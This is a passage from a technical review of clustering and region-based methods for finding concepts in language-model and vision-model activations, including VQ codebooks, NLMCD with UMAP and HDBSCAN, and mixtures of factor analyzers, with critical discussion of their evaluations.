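K-means matched or beat hierarchical clustering on the same data and improved further with more data. The test does not obviously favour either method, but it measures only how well clusters recover labels that the model had just learned to predict. It provides little evidence about the unexpected groups that made the original study interesting. Yu and colleagues object that k-means assumes spherical clusters and may miss irregular ones. However, Ward's criterion also favours compact clusters because, like k-means, it tries to keep the total squared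 distance between points and their cluster centres small. Density-based methods do not assume that clusters are compact.

### Learning a codebook

More recent methods replace clustering with vector quantization, which represents each activation by one vector (a code) from a fixed list (a codebook). K-means centroids also form a codebook, but the newer methods add a small trained encoder network that adjusts the activations before they are assigned to codes, and a trained decoder that reconstructs activations from the codes.

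Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, apply this across two layers. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, takes activations from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of BERT, and learns to reconstruct those of a higher one, such as layer 12. They argue that information persists from layer to layer, so a study of one layer sees duplicates of the same features. The encoder blends each activation x with a transformed copy,

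z = (1 − α)x + α × normalized(Wx + b)

where training sets W, b and α, and α can't exceed 0.5. This keeps z close to the original activation. The method then computes the squared distance from z to each of 400 codes. When analysing an input, it picks the nearest code. During training, it picks one of the five nearest at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−squared distance). A code at squared distance 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely as one at squared distance 2. This randomness helps to keep more of the codes in use.

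Each code ej is a moving average of the encoded activations assigned to it. After every batch of training data, the method updates a count Nj and a sum sj:

Nj ← 0.99 Nj + 0.01 × (number of activations assigned to code j)

sj ← 0.99 sj + 0.01 × (sum of those activations)

ej = sj / Nj

This is essentially the centroid step of k-means, spread over many small batches. Training also penalizes the distance between z and its code, so the encoder learns to place activations near the codes. The decoder receives the codes for the whole sentence, but it can also use the encoded activations from before quantization. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the codes contain all the information the decoder needs.

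*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC) is a simpler method from an overlapping team, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026). It works on a single layer and always assigns an activation to the nearest of 400 codes. The starting codes are activations chosen to lie far apart. If a code goes unused for 100 training steps, the method moves it to an activation that the current codes represent badly. After training, it runs through the data once more and averages the encoded activations assigned to each code to get that code's concept vector.

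VQLC solves the memory problem. With activations from the language model Qwen2.5-3B, it needed about 2.5 gigabytes and 9 minutes to cluster 500,000 tokens. K-means took 7 minutes but used 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000, and failed on larger samples. VQLC uses less memory than k-means because it processes the data in small batches, which versions of k-means can also do.

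### Ratings by people and models

Garg and colleagues tested CLVQ-VAE by showing 14 people word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews themselves, and asking them to guess whether the model had predicted a positive or negative label. Participants were right 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's codes and 54.1% with clusters from LACOAT, where chance is 50%. Agreement was also higher with CLVQ-VAE (a kappa of 0.86 compared with 0.59). Word clouds with an obvious sentiment make this task easy, so a single concept containing every positive word would do very well. The task doesn't test whether people can recognize anything more specific.

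Four language models also rated how well each concept explained a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, compared with 1.82 for the same method on one layer, 1.80 for a cross-layer sparse autoencoder and 1.68 for hierarchical clustering. All four averages are below "fair", and the language models agreed only weakly with each other on two of the three datasets.

VQLC did better in a similar test. Three language models ranked its concepts against those of k-means and LACOAT for 50 examples in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. VQLC had the best average rank in eight combinations, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. The judges' instructions favoured concepts that matched the specific topic of the input, so this test is better evidence of detail than the word-cloud study. But the judges saw only ten words or five sentences from each concept.

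### Removing a centroid's direction

Both codebook methods test their concepts by removing them, as LACOAT does, but they project the concept vector out of the activation instead of subtracting it:

h′ = h − [(h·c) / |c|²] c

Here c is the code or centroid, and h′ is perpendicular to it. This operation treats the cluster as a vector again. Projection does not depend on the length of c, so clusters centred at (4, 0) and (12, 0) lead to the same change.

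Garg and colleagues find the most important word in a sentence, look up its code, and project that code out of the activation for the whole sentence. A separate classifier, trained on unmodified activations, then predicts the label. CLVQ-VAE lowered this classifier's accuracy the most in five of the 12 combinations of four language models and three datasets, hierarchical clustering in three, the single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each.

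The largest drop was on film reviews with RoBERTa, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Garg and colleagues describe this as evidence that the concept matters, but removing all information about sentiment should leave accuracy at about 50%. At 5.9%, reversing the classifier's answers would recover nearly every label, so the information is still there. The projection has moved activations to the wrong side of the boundary.

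This can happen in the earlier example, where projecting (10, 1) out of (10, 0.5) gives about (0.05, −0.50). The large coordinate that all reviews share almost disappears, and the sentiment changes sign. The sign will change for most reviews if the code of the most important word expresses more sentiment than the sentence as a whole. The difference between a positive centroid (10, 1) and a negative one (10, −1) is (0, 2). Projecting that vector out of (10, 0.5) gives (10, 0), which removes the sentiment and leaves the rest intact. A difference in means therefore erases the concept better in this example, because a centroid also includes whatever the concept's examples share with everything else.

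A control experiment tested whether removing other codes would lower accuracy as much as removing the code chosen for the sentence. Removing the chosen code lowered accuracy more in eight of nine combinations, though the size of the difference varied. For film reviews with RoBERTa, accuracy was 62.0% after other codes were removed, so most of the drop was specific to the chosen code. For news topics with the same model, removing other codes reduced accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%, compared with 9.9% for the chosen code, so most of that drop would have occurred with an unrelated concept. The control was also more likely to use codes far from the chosen one, which makes specificity easier to show.

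VQLC's test is closer to LACOAT's because it modifies the last layer and uses the language model's own output. The table gives the average change in the model's confidence in its prediction. Each cell lists the results for news topics, film reviews and toxic comments, in that order.

| Model | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical (LACOAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.726 / 0.493 / 0.466 | 0.718 / 0.499 / 0.483 | 0.722 / 0.484 / 0.481 |
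| BERT | 0.749 / 0.495 / 0.479 | 0.504 / 0.508 / 0.482 | 0.748 / 0.502 / 0.480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.028 / 0.060 / 0.123 | 0.010 / 0.023 / 0.050 | 0.026 / 0.041 / 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.195 / 0.090 / 0.168 | 0.203 / 0.063 / 0.157 | 0.196 / 0.063 / 0.167 |

VQLC had the largest effect in seven of the 12 combinations and k-means in the other five. The average effects are 0.34 for VQLC, 0.33 for LACOAT and 0.31 for k-means, and about two-thirds of the gap between VQLC and k-means comes from news topics with BERT. VQLC leads more clearly on Llama, but all the effects there are small. The choice of clustering method makes little difference on this measure, and the main reasons to prefer VQLC are its memory use and the model ratings.

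The comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on how the SAE's features are removed. In Garg and colleagues' test, projecting out the ten most active features had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen. These SAEs subtract the average activation before encoding, so their features probably contain less of the shared component that makes removing a centroid disruptive. Yu, Garg and colleagues instead turned SAE features into clusters by grouping tokens with the same most active feature and averaging their activations. With a newer Qwen model, VQLC had larger effects than these SAE clusters on all three datasets (0.44, 0.30 and 0.30, compared with 0.34, 0.06 and 0.09).

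They also tried the more common method of setting an SAE's five most active features to zero and decoding the result. For toxic comments, this changed Qwen's confidence by 0.33, slightly more than VQLC's 0.30. For news topics, it changed Gemma-3-4B's confidence by 0.23, compared with VQLC's 0.18. VQLC caused the larger change in the other four combinations of dataset and model. Setting five features to zero is a larger intervention than removing one vector, so neither comparison shows which representation is better.

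None of these tests shows that the model uses the cluster as a region. Little computation remains between the last layer and the output, so a large effect there provides little evidence about how the model reached its answer. Removal uses only the cluster's centroid, so it would give the same result if the cluster were ten times as wide. A more direct test would replace an activation with its cluster's centroid, or with another member of the cluster, and check whether the output stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on image networks by feeding reconstructed activations back into the model.

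## Density-based clusters as curved concepts (NLMCD)

K-means and Ward clustering favour compact groups, so they tend to split a concept into several clusters if its activations lie along a curve. Non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery (NLMCD) instead looks for regions of any shape where activations are dense. It builds on a linear method that represents concepts as subspaces.

### Subspaces that add up to the whole activation

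*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) treats a concept as a linear subspace, which can have many dimensions but has to pass through the origin. It groups the activations at every position of an image network's last feature map by sparse subspace clustering, which writes each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible. An activation in a low-dimensional subspace needs only a few others from that subspace, so its sum mostly uses those. A second algorithm then uses the weights to group the activations into clusters. PCA finds the main directions of each cluster, which define the concept's subspace.

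These clusters aren't confined to one region of the space, so points can share a cluster however far apart they are. For example, (1, 1) and (10, 10) can share a cluster because they lie on the same line through the origin.

The subspaces rarely fill the whole activation space, so MCD adds a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them. Every activation then splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the remainder:

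h = h1 + h2 + … + hn + h⊥

If only linear operations follow the layer, the output for a class is w·h plus a constant, and it splits in the same way:

w·h = w·h1 + w·h2 + … + w·hn + w·h⊥

Vielhaben and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds for any choice of subspaces, even random ones, because the remainder absorbs whatever the concepts miss. A separate score therefore measures how much of the class's weight vector w the concepts cover:

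η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w in the remainder. If w = (2, 1, −1) and the concepts cover the first two coordinates, then η = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83.

On ten ImageNet classes and a version of ResNet-50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach η = 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 directions. However, MCD's subspaces had 44.2 dimensions on average, or roughly 210 in total. MCD therefore gives a shorter list of concepts but doesn't describe the weight vector with fewer numbers. Replacing sparse subspace clustering with k-means shortened the list further, to 2.7 concepts of 74.7 dimensions each, but these were so broad that they were hard to distinguish.

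Vielhaben and colleagues also removed parts of images in order of how much each part's concept contributed to the output. Accuracy fell faster with MCD's concepts than with those from k-means or ACE. With PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept.

Completeness links each concept to the output only if the layer is followed entirely by linear operations. Earlier layers feed into non-linear operations, which could use curved structures. The MCD paper mentions this possibility but doesn't explore it.

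### Finding dense groups of any shape

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2025) defines concepts as manifolds, which may be curved. To find them, NLMCD compresses the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, finds dense groups with the HDBSCAN algorithm, and gives every activation a degree of membership in each group.

UMAP links each activation to its nearest neighbours (30 in the language-model study described below). It then arranges the points in the lower-dimensional space so that linked points stay close and others move apart. It preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves the distances between them.

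HDBSCAN searches for what the documentation of the software library hdbscan calls islands of density in a sea of noise. For each point, it measures the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, known as the core distance, which is small in crowded areas. It then replaces the distance between two points a and b with

max(core distance of a, core distance of b, actual distance)

Two points 1 unit apart count as 3 apart if one of them has a core distance of 3. This pushes isolated points away from everything else, so a stray point can't easily connect two groups.

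The algorithm next connects all the points and then cuts the connections from longest to shortest, which splits the data into smaller and smaller groups. If a fragment is below a minimum size, its points drop out of the larger group without forming a new one. The remaining splits form a tree. In the language-model study, the concepts are the groups at the tips of this tree, and points outside all of them are noise.

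HDBSCAN only requires a cluster to be an unbroken chain of closely packed points, so a cluster can be a crescent or a ring, such as the circle formed by the days of the week in some models' activations. But HDBSCAN finds round blobs just as readily, and it doesn't give an equation for a curve or a coordinate along it. Calling every cluster a manifold is therefore an assumption about its shape.

Each activation has one membership per group, a number between 0 and 1. Its memberships can add up to less than 1, unlike the responsibilities in a Gaussian mixture, which always add up to 1. Any shortfall from 1 represents noise or uncertainty.

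### Compressing before clustering

Density is hard to detect in many dimensions because the points are so spread out. umap-learn's own guide, *Using UMAP for Clustering*, illustrates this with 70,000 images of handwritten digits. When PCA reduced the images to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN placed only 17% of them in clusters, though it got nearly all of those right. When UMAP reduced them to two dimensions, HDBSCAN placed 99% of them. For the images it placed, agreement with the true digits was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for k-means on the original pixels. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) reports similar gains on several other datasets and finds that UMAP made the density setting much easier to choose.

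Those datasets mostly contain separate groups. Activations might instead vary continuously, in which case UMAP can create groups that aren't in the data. According to the umap-learn guide, UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and can split a cluster into pieces. In a test with artificial data, *ScaleMAP* (2026) shows that UMAP shrank a thin bridge between two clusters and drew the clusters at the same size, although their true sizes differed. Both distortions change the densities that HDBSCAN uses to find clusters.

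One direct comparison of HDBSCAN with and without UMAP on a neural network's activations is in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), which studies a network that decodes radio signals. With UMAP, HDBSCAN clustered about 24,000 samples into 1,176 groups that had no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it clustered 19,000 samples into 139 groups that were easier to interpret. The researchers suspect that UMAP caused tearing. The comparison covers only one network of an unusual kind, but it shows that higher coverage after UMAP doesn't guarantee better concepts.

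### The concept-based alignment score

The main use of NLMCD so far is to compare representations, for example two layers of one model or two models. Clusters from different runs have no shared numbering, so the concept-based alignment (CBA) score compares pairs of inputs instead. If P(i) is the list of memberships of input i, the similarity of inputs i and j under that clustering is

s(i, j) = 1 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between P(i) and P(j))

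Two inputs have a similarity of 1 if they are wholly in the same cluster and 0 if they are wholly in different clusters. CBA is 1 minus the average absolute difference between a pair's similarity under one clustering and its similarity under the other, over all pairs of inputs.

Take three tokens, A, B and C, and two clusterings with two clusters each. The clusterings differ only in that B's cluster assignment is less certain in the second.

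| Token | Memberships, first clustering | Memberships, second clustering |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The similarities are

- A and B: 1 under the first clustering, and 1 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.8 under the second
- A and C: 0 under both
- B and C: 0 under the first, and 1 − ½ × (0.6 + 1) = 0.2 under the second

The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.13, so CBA is about 0.87. Swapping the two columns of memberships in either clustering would not change the CBA.

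This formula gives two noise tokens a similarity of 1, the same as two tokens in one cluster, because both have zero membership in every cluster. A noise token and a fully clustered one have a similarity of 0.5. The more noise there is, the more the score depends on whether two clusterings leave out the same inputs.

### Four vision transformers

The vision study applied NLMCD to four vision transformers whose training ranged from fully supervised, with labelled images, to self-supervised, without labels. Vielhaben and colleagues found in a sanity check of the alignment score that concepts defined as manifolds had an advantage over linear ones.

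The clustering classified much of the data as noise. According to the later language-model study, clusters typically covered only about 20% of a vision model's activations.

The study's main finding is that models trained with more supervision had less semantic structure in their representations, possibly because a network trained on labels can discard whatever doesn't help tell the labels apart. But the study compared only four models, and they differ in more than the amount of supervision. The finding also covers only the structure captured by dense clusters, which leave out most of the activations.

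### Nine language models

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, applied the method to language models with the same settings. They studied nine models: GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen3, and five 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama-3.1 family or built on it. They ran 5,000 Wikipedia sentences through each model and kept the same 100,000 token positions in every layer.

The NLMCD paper scales each activation to length 1 before clustering, which discards its distance from the origin. The clusters therefore group activations by direction and can't show whether that distance matters to a concept.

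The median coverage was 0.45, so in a typical layer more than half of the tokens belonged to no cluster. Coverage fell from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones. Some tokens were left out because the settings require at least 50 tokens per cluster. A concept that appears 30 times in the sample can't form a cluster, however close together its activations are. A larger sample might recover it, but HDBSCAN requires too much computation well beyond 100,000 tokens.

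Cluster validity compares the density within clusters with the density between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The median was 0.27, compared with about 0.5 for vision models. The clusters are moderately separated and cover less than half of the data, though Specht and colleagues regard these figures as support for the method.

They also compared distances before and after UMAP. The typical error was 10 to 12 times the average original distance in early layers and 3 to 4 times in later ones. Much of this error may come from a difference in scale. If UMAP made every distance five times longer, it would preserve the shape of the data perfectly, but the error would still be at least 4 times the average original distance. The measure therefore doesn't show how badly UMAP distorts the clusters.

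### The neighbouring-layer test

Adjacent layers of a model should resemble each other more than distant ones, because each layer makes a limited change to the activations. Specht and colleagues used this expectation to compare CBA with three alternatives. One uses 512 principal components as its concepts. The other two are versions of centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure that compares whole activation spaces without dividing them into concepts.

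The table shows how often the layer most similar to a given layer was its direct neighbour, and how many standard deviations the best neighbour's score was above the average for that layer (the z-score).

| Measure | Neighbour ranked first | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 98.3% | 1.87 |
| Linear CKA | 97.8% | 1.29 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 100% | 1.71 |
| CBA with NLMCD | 99.7% | 2.52 |

All four measures nearly always found the neighbour, so they differed meaningfully only in z-score. CBA had the highest z-score on all nine checkpoints. It also showed detail that linear CKA did not, including two blocks of similar layers, one in the middle and one near the end. Different sizes of Qwen aligned well with each other at similar relative depths, but Qwen and Llama aligned only weakly.

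A high z-score means that similarity drops off sharply beyond the adjacent layers. By this measure, CBA is more sensitive than the alternatives, but that doesn't show that curved concepts are the reason. NLMCD also differs from PCA in that it forms clusters, sets noise aside and passes the activations through UMAP first. The language-model study doesn't include k-means, which would have helped separate these effects.

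Noise also makes CBA's values harder to interpret. Suppose that every token belongs either wholly to one of many clusters or to none. With 45% coverage, two unrelated clusterings would score about 0.63. If we also assume similar cluster sizes and the roughly 300 clusters per layer found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two clusterings that agreed on which tokens were noise but grouped the rest in unrelated ways would score above 0.99. Graded memberships make these figures only approximate, but a high score may still largely mean that two layers leave the same tokens unclustered.

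### Syntax, meaning and translation

Specht and colleagues had another language model classify each cluster as semantic, syntactic or mixed, based on its most frequent tokens, example contexts and the model's next-token predictions. Of the 9,398 clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 45.7% were semantic, 45.1% were syntactic (including word forms, punctuation and position in the sentence) and 9.1% were mixed. Of the 11,496 clusters in Qwen3-8B, 39.8% were semantic and 53.2% were syntactic. The syntactic share stayed high through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two-thirds of Qwen's, then fell as mixed clusters became more common.

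By contrast, most labels for the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues found in BERT described meanings, but the researchers had removed function words such as "the" beforehand. Frequent function words and punctuation marks easily reach the minimum cluster size of 50 tokens, while many specific meanings don't. The balance between syntax and meaning therefore depends partly on the sample and this minimum.

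To compare languages, the researchers built clusters from a mixture of English and Mandarin text. They then took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences. For each sentence, they added up its tokens' memberships in each cluster and scaled the totals to sum to 1. The overlap between two sentences is the sum, over all clusters, of the smaller of their two values. As a control, they paired the English sentences with random Mandarin ones.

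| Model | Overlap, translations | Overlap, random pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

The comparison with random pairs is essential. In Qwen3-4B, they overlap 80% as much as translations do, presumably because most sentences share things like punctuation. The remaining overlap is small, but it is larger in Qwen than in GPT-2, as expected given that Qwen learned from much more Mandarin. It is largest in early layers, where it reaches 0.12 in Qwen3-4B. Among the labeled shared clusters, those about meaning stood out in these layers, but much of the difference between translations and random pairs came from unlabeled clusters. The results are evidence that Llama and Qwen each represent some concepts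 the same way in English and Mandarin, but only weak evidence about what those concepts are.

### Changes during training

The Tulu 3 models show how clusters change as developers turn a base model into an assistant. The developers trained Llama-3.1-8B first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on preferences between pairs of answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

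CBA between the same layer at different training stages stayed above 0.8. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. The DPO model and the final model were closest, with a CBA of 0.85–0.86 in most layers. In most comparisons, CBA dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed lower until about layer 22. In all of them, it dropped at the last layer. Specht and colleagues conclude that most concepts form during the original training and change only moderately afterwards.

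The order of the stages is plausible and has support from separate evidence that DPO left about 81% of the fine-tuned model's parameters unchanged. The absolute values are harder to judge because the study used a single random seed for UMAP and did not estimate how much CBA would vary between repeated runs on the same model.

To see what changed at layer 15, the researchers matched individual clusters from the fine-tuned and DPO models. They accepted a match if the CBA difference, adapted to compare two single clusters, was below 0.0025. In layer 14, a cluster of month names matched another cluster of month names, but one of the closest matches in layer 15 was between "name beginnings" and "equality symbols". The researchers take such matches as a sign that the concepts changed.

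This is partly because the cost is low for any two small clusters. Two clusters of 50 tokens each, with full memberships and no tokens in common, would have a cost of about 0.001 and count as a match. The layer-15 matches may therefore reflect small clusters or poor labels as well as a real change.

### Alignment without intervention

MCD's completeness links each concept to the class output by simple arithmetic. NLMCD allows more flexible shapes but lacks that link, and neither NLMCD study uses an intervention in its place. The closest substitute in the language-model study is a classification of what best explains each cluster. The labelling model classified 93.4% of Llama's clusters and 96.3% of Qwen3-8B's as reflecting the current token and its context. It classified the rest as also reflecting the predicted next token, and none as reflecting the prediction alone. However, even a cluster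 that fits the current token perfectly could have no effect on what the model does next.

Alignment scores can't fill this gap, because two models can share a structure that neither of them uses. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used interventions to measure separately how well methods extract concepts, translate them between models and keep them consistent. Methods that optimized one of these kinds of alignment didn't reliably achieve the others.

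Intervening on NLMCD's clusters is possible but awkward, because HDBSCAN defines them in the space that UMAP creates, while an intervention has to change the original activation. An analyst could average the original activations of a cluster's members and move an activation towards that average. But NLMCD can find ring-shaped clusters, and the average of a ring falls in its empty middle, so such a cluster has no natural target for steering.

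## Mixtures of factor analyzers: Gaussian regions in language models

Shafran and colleagues fit regions directly to a language model's activations. They skip the compression step that NLMCD uses, so an analyst can easily use the regions in an intervention. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), is a Gaussian mixture in which each region has its own centroid and a few directions of its own. They compared it with concept vectors and SAEs on steering and on localization, which means finding the part of an activation that causally carries a given variable.

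### A centroid and a few local directions

An unrestricted Gaussian mixture has far too many parameters to fit to a language model's activations. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the covariance of a single region has about 8.4 million parameters. With 32,000 regions, the mixture would have over 30 times as many parameters as the language model.

Factor analysis avoids this by assuming that a few hidden factors cause most of the variation. Within region k, an activation is

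h = μk + Wk z + ε

Here μk is the centroid. Each column of the matrix Wk, called a loading, is a direction in which the region's activations vary, and z holds one coordinate per loading. The coordinates follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term, ε, is noise that is independent in each dimension. Its variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share. The covariance of the region is then

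Ck = Wk Wkᵀ + Ψ

With ten loadings, Wk contains 40,960 numbers, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix. As in any Gaussian mixture, the density p(h) is the sum of the regions' densities, each weighted by that region's share of the data.

Training starts from the k-means centroids, with random loadings and equal shares, and uses gradient descent to maximize the probability of the observed activations. Shafran and colleagues also tried starting from randomly chosen activations, which took slightly fewer steps but ended with a worse fit. Starting from random points in activation space was slower and often gave poor solutions.

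A two-dimensional example shows what the loadings add. One region has centroid μ = (4, 0), a single loading W = (0, 2), and noise with variance 1 in each dimension. Its variance is 1 horizontally and 2² + 1 = 5 vertically, so the region is a tall ellipse. A second region is round, with centroid (6.5, 3), no loadings and the same noise. The activation h = (4, 3) is 3 units from the tall region's centroid and 2.5 units from the round region's, so k-means would assign it to the round region. If the two regions have equal shares, the mixture instead gives the tall region a responsibility of about 80%, because a deviation of 3 units is ordinary along that region's long axis.

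The best estimate of the coordinates within a region is

z = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where I is the identity matrix. With one loading and unit noise, this simplifies to

z = W·(h − μ) / (1 + |W|²) = 6 / 5 = 1.2

The reconstruction is μ + Wz = (4, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 2) = (4, 2.4). Its vertical coordinate is 2.4 rather than 3 because a fifth of the vertical variance in the model is noise.

MFA splits an activation into a centroid, which gives its approximate location, and a local offset Wz, which describes how it differs from its neighbours. If several regions share responsibility for the activation, the full reconstruction is the average of their reconstructions, weighted by responsibility. MFA keeps some of the information that k-means loses by storing only the centroid, but it still has no way to add up two unrelated concepts that occur together.

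### Why only the subspace has meaning

The loadings of a region are not unique. Suppose a region in three dimensions has the loadings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The pair (√2, √2, 0) and (√2, −√2, 0) gives the same covariance, with a variance of 4 in each of the first two dimensions before noise. Both pairs make the data equally probable, so training does not favor either. In general, replacing W with WQ, where Q is any rotation or reflection, leaves WWᵀ unchanged. The data determine the subspace that the loadings span and how far the region stretches within it, but not the individual loadings.

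Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the unit of analysis. They also examine some single loadings, many of which are meaningful. For example, one region in Gemma covers uses of the word "developing". Adding one of its loadings to an activation promotes words for symptoms and diseases, adding another promotes "countries" and "nations", and adding a third promotes terms from drug development. They present such cases as qualitative evidence, since a second training run could produce different axes for the same subspace.

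The loadings often promoted such sub-themes even when the activation started outside the region. In those cases the loadings worked like ordinary concept vectors, which an analyst can add to any activation.

### Broad and narrow regions

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at layers roughly one third and two thirds of the way through each model. Shafran and colleagues trained three mixtures for each layer, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, for 12 in total. Each region had ten loadings. They trained the mixtures on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text dataset, and ran k-means on 4 million of them to set the starting centroids.

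To describe the regions, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read 25 typical contexts from each region in a sample. It labelled a region narrow if the contexts shared a specific word or structure, and broad if they covered a wider theme. One narrow region in Llama contains the word "National" in different contexts, and one broad region contains genres of film. Larger mixtures had more narrow regions. The balance shifted towards narrow regions in Gemma, but most regions in Llama were still broad in the mixture with 32,000 regions. The researchers suggest that differences in architecture may partly explain why the models differ.

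They also had the model label each end of each loading as semantic, if the contexts there shared a meaning, or syntactic, if they shared a form such as capitalization. Narrow regions had more syntactic loadings and broad ones more semantic loadings. The share of semantic loadings rose with the number of regions. These labels are less certain than the labels for regions, because three people agreed perfectly on whether regions were broad or narrow but had low agreement on loadings (kappa of 0.29).

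Broad concepts often spanned several regions. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, GPT-5-mini compared the contexts of each region with those of its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. On average, about 39% of a region's neighbours shared its theme.

The comparison lacks a baseline of randomly chosen regions, but few random pairs among thousands would probably share a theme. The number of regions a concept covers also depends on the size of the mixture, since a larger mixture can split the same activations more finely. Shafran and colleagues interpret the neighbourhoods as evidence of non-linear concepts, but their test doesn't measure curvature, and neighbouring regions could also lie along a straight line or in a flat subspace.

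### Reconstruction error

The local offsets capture a useful part of what the centroids leave out. The table gives each method's mean squared error in reconstructing 10 million activations from Wikipedia. Errors can be compared only within a row, because activations differ in size between layers.

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 32,000 | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
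| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions reconstructed activations at least as well as k-means with 32,000 centroids, although it stores only 11,000 vectors. With the same number of regions, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of MFA. Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 8,000 reduced MFA's error more than increasing it from 8,000 to 32,000 did.

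In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the largest mixture had lower error than the SAE in layer 18 of Gemma, and all three mixtures had lower error than the SAE in layer 8 of Llama. The SAEs had lower error in the other two layers. Shafran and colleagues nevertheless write that SAEs had the lower error in every setting.

MFA can do badly on activations unlike its training data. It assigns even an activation far from every region to one of them, with a large reconstruction error. HDBSCAN would label such a point as noise. An analyst using MFA could identify these points by checking the density p(h), which should be very low.

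### Two parts against many

The largest difference between MFA and SAEs in the paper concerns how much of a decomposition people can understand. Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method, labelled every part as interpretable or not, and computed

interpretable fraction = (total length of the interpretable parts) / (total length of all parts)

The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs. By simple count, about 75% of the active SAE features were not interpretable from the context.

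The procedures for judging the parts differed. For SAEs, a language model decided whether each active feature's description was relevant to the word in its context. These descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public database, and another language model wrote them from the inputs that activate each feature most strongly. The judging model can therefore find a description irrelevant because it is poor or doesn't cover the feature's weaker activations.

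To judge MFA's local offset, graduate students compared the activation's ten nearest neighbours in the region with the ten farthest points. They accepted the offset if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was weak or absent among the distant points. This test was probably easier to pass than the one for SAE features, because the students could look for any concept shared by examples close to the activation, while an SAE feature had to match a description written in advance.

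The formula also favours decompositions with few parts. MFA has two, a centroid and an offset, and the centroid can be much longer. If the centroid has length 10 and the offset length 2, a decomposition with an interpretable centroid and a meaningless offset still scores 10/12, or 0.83. Some of the centroid's length may come from what all activations have in common, which isn't specific to any concept. K-means has only one part, so it would score 1 whenever the cluster's description fitted. Its larger reconstruction error wouldn't lower the score, because the formula doesn't count what a decomposition leaves out.

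The result does support the more modest claim that someone who wants to know what an activation represents can read one region's theme and one comparison within it, instead of dozens of features that mostly seem unrelated to the text. The figures 0.96 and 0.29 don't measure how much more accurate that explanation is.

### Swapping a city's continent or an answer's position

Localization is a stricter test because it changes the model's computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, runs a language model on two prompts. It takes the part of the second run's activation that supposedly carries a variable, copies it into the first run, and checks whether the output changes as it should. The score is the share of prompt pairs with the expected output. Shafran and colleagues used two of the benchmark's tasks.

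The first comes from *RAVEL* (2024) and concerns three attributes of cities: continent, country and language. Suppose the first prompt is about Paris and the second about Tokyo. If the intervention replaces Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the model should continue "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia" but still place Paris in France. Half of the first prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so an intervention that did nothing would be right about half the time.

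The second task is multiple-choice question answering (MCQA), with trivial questions such as what colour a box is when the prompt has just said it is brown. The variable is the position of the correct option, which the model may work out before it retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the first question has options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the second question uses other letters and its second option is correct. Replacing the first question's position with the second's should make the model answer B. If the swap transfers the answer itself, the model will instead give a letter from the second question.

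The methods differ in how much they learn from the task:

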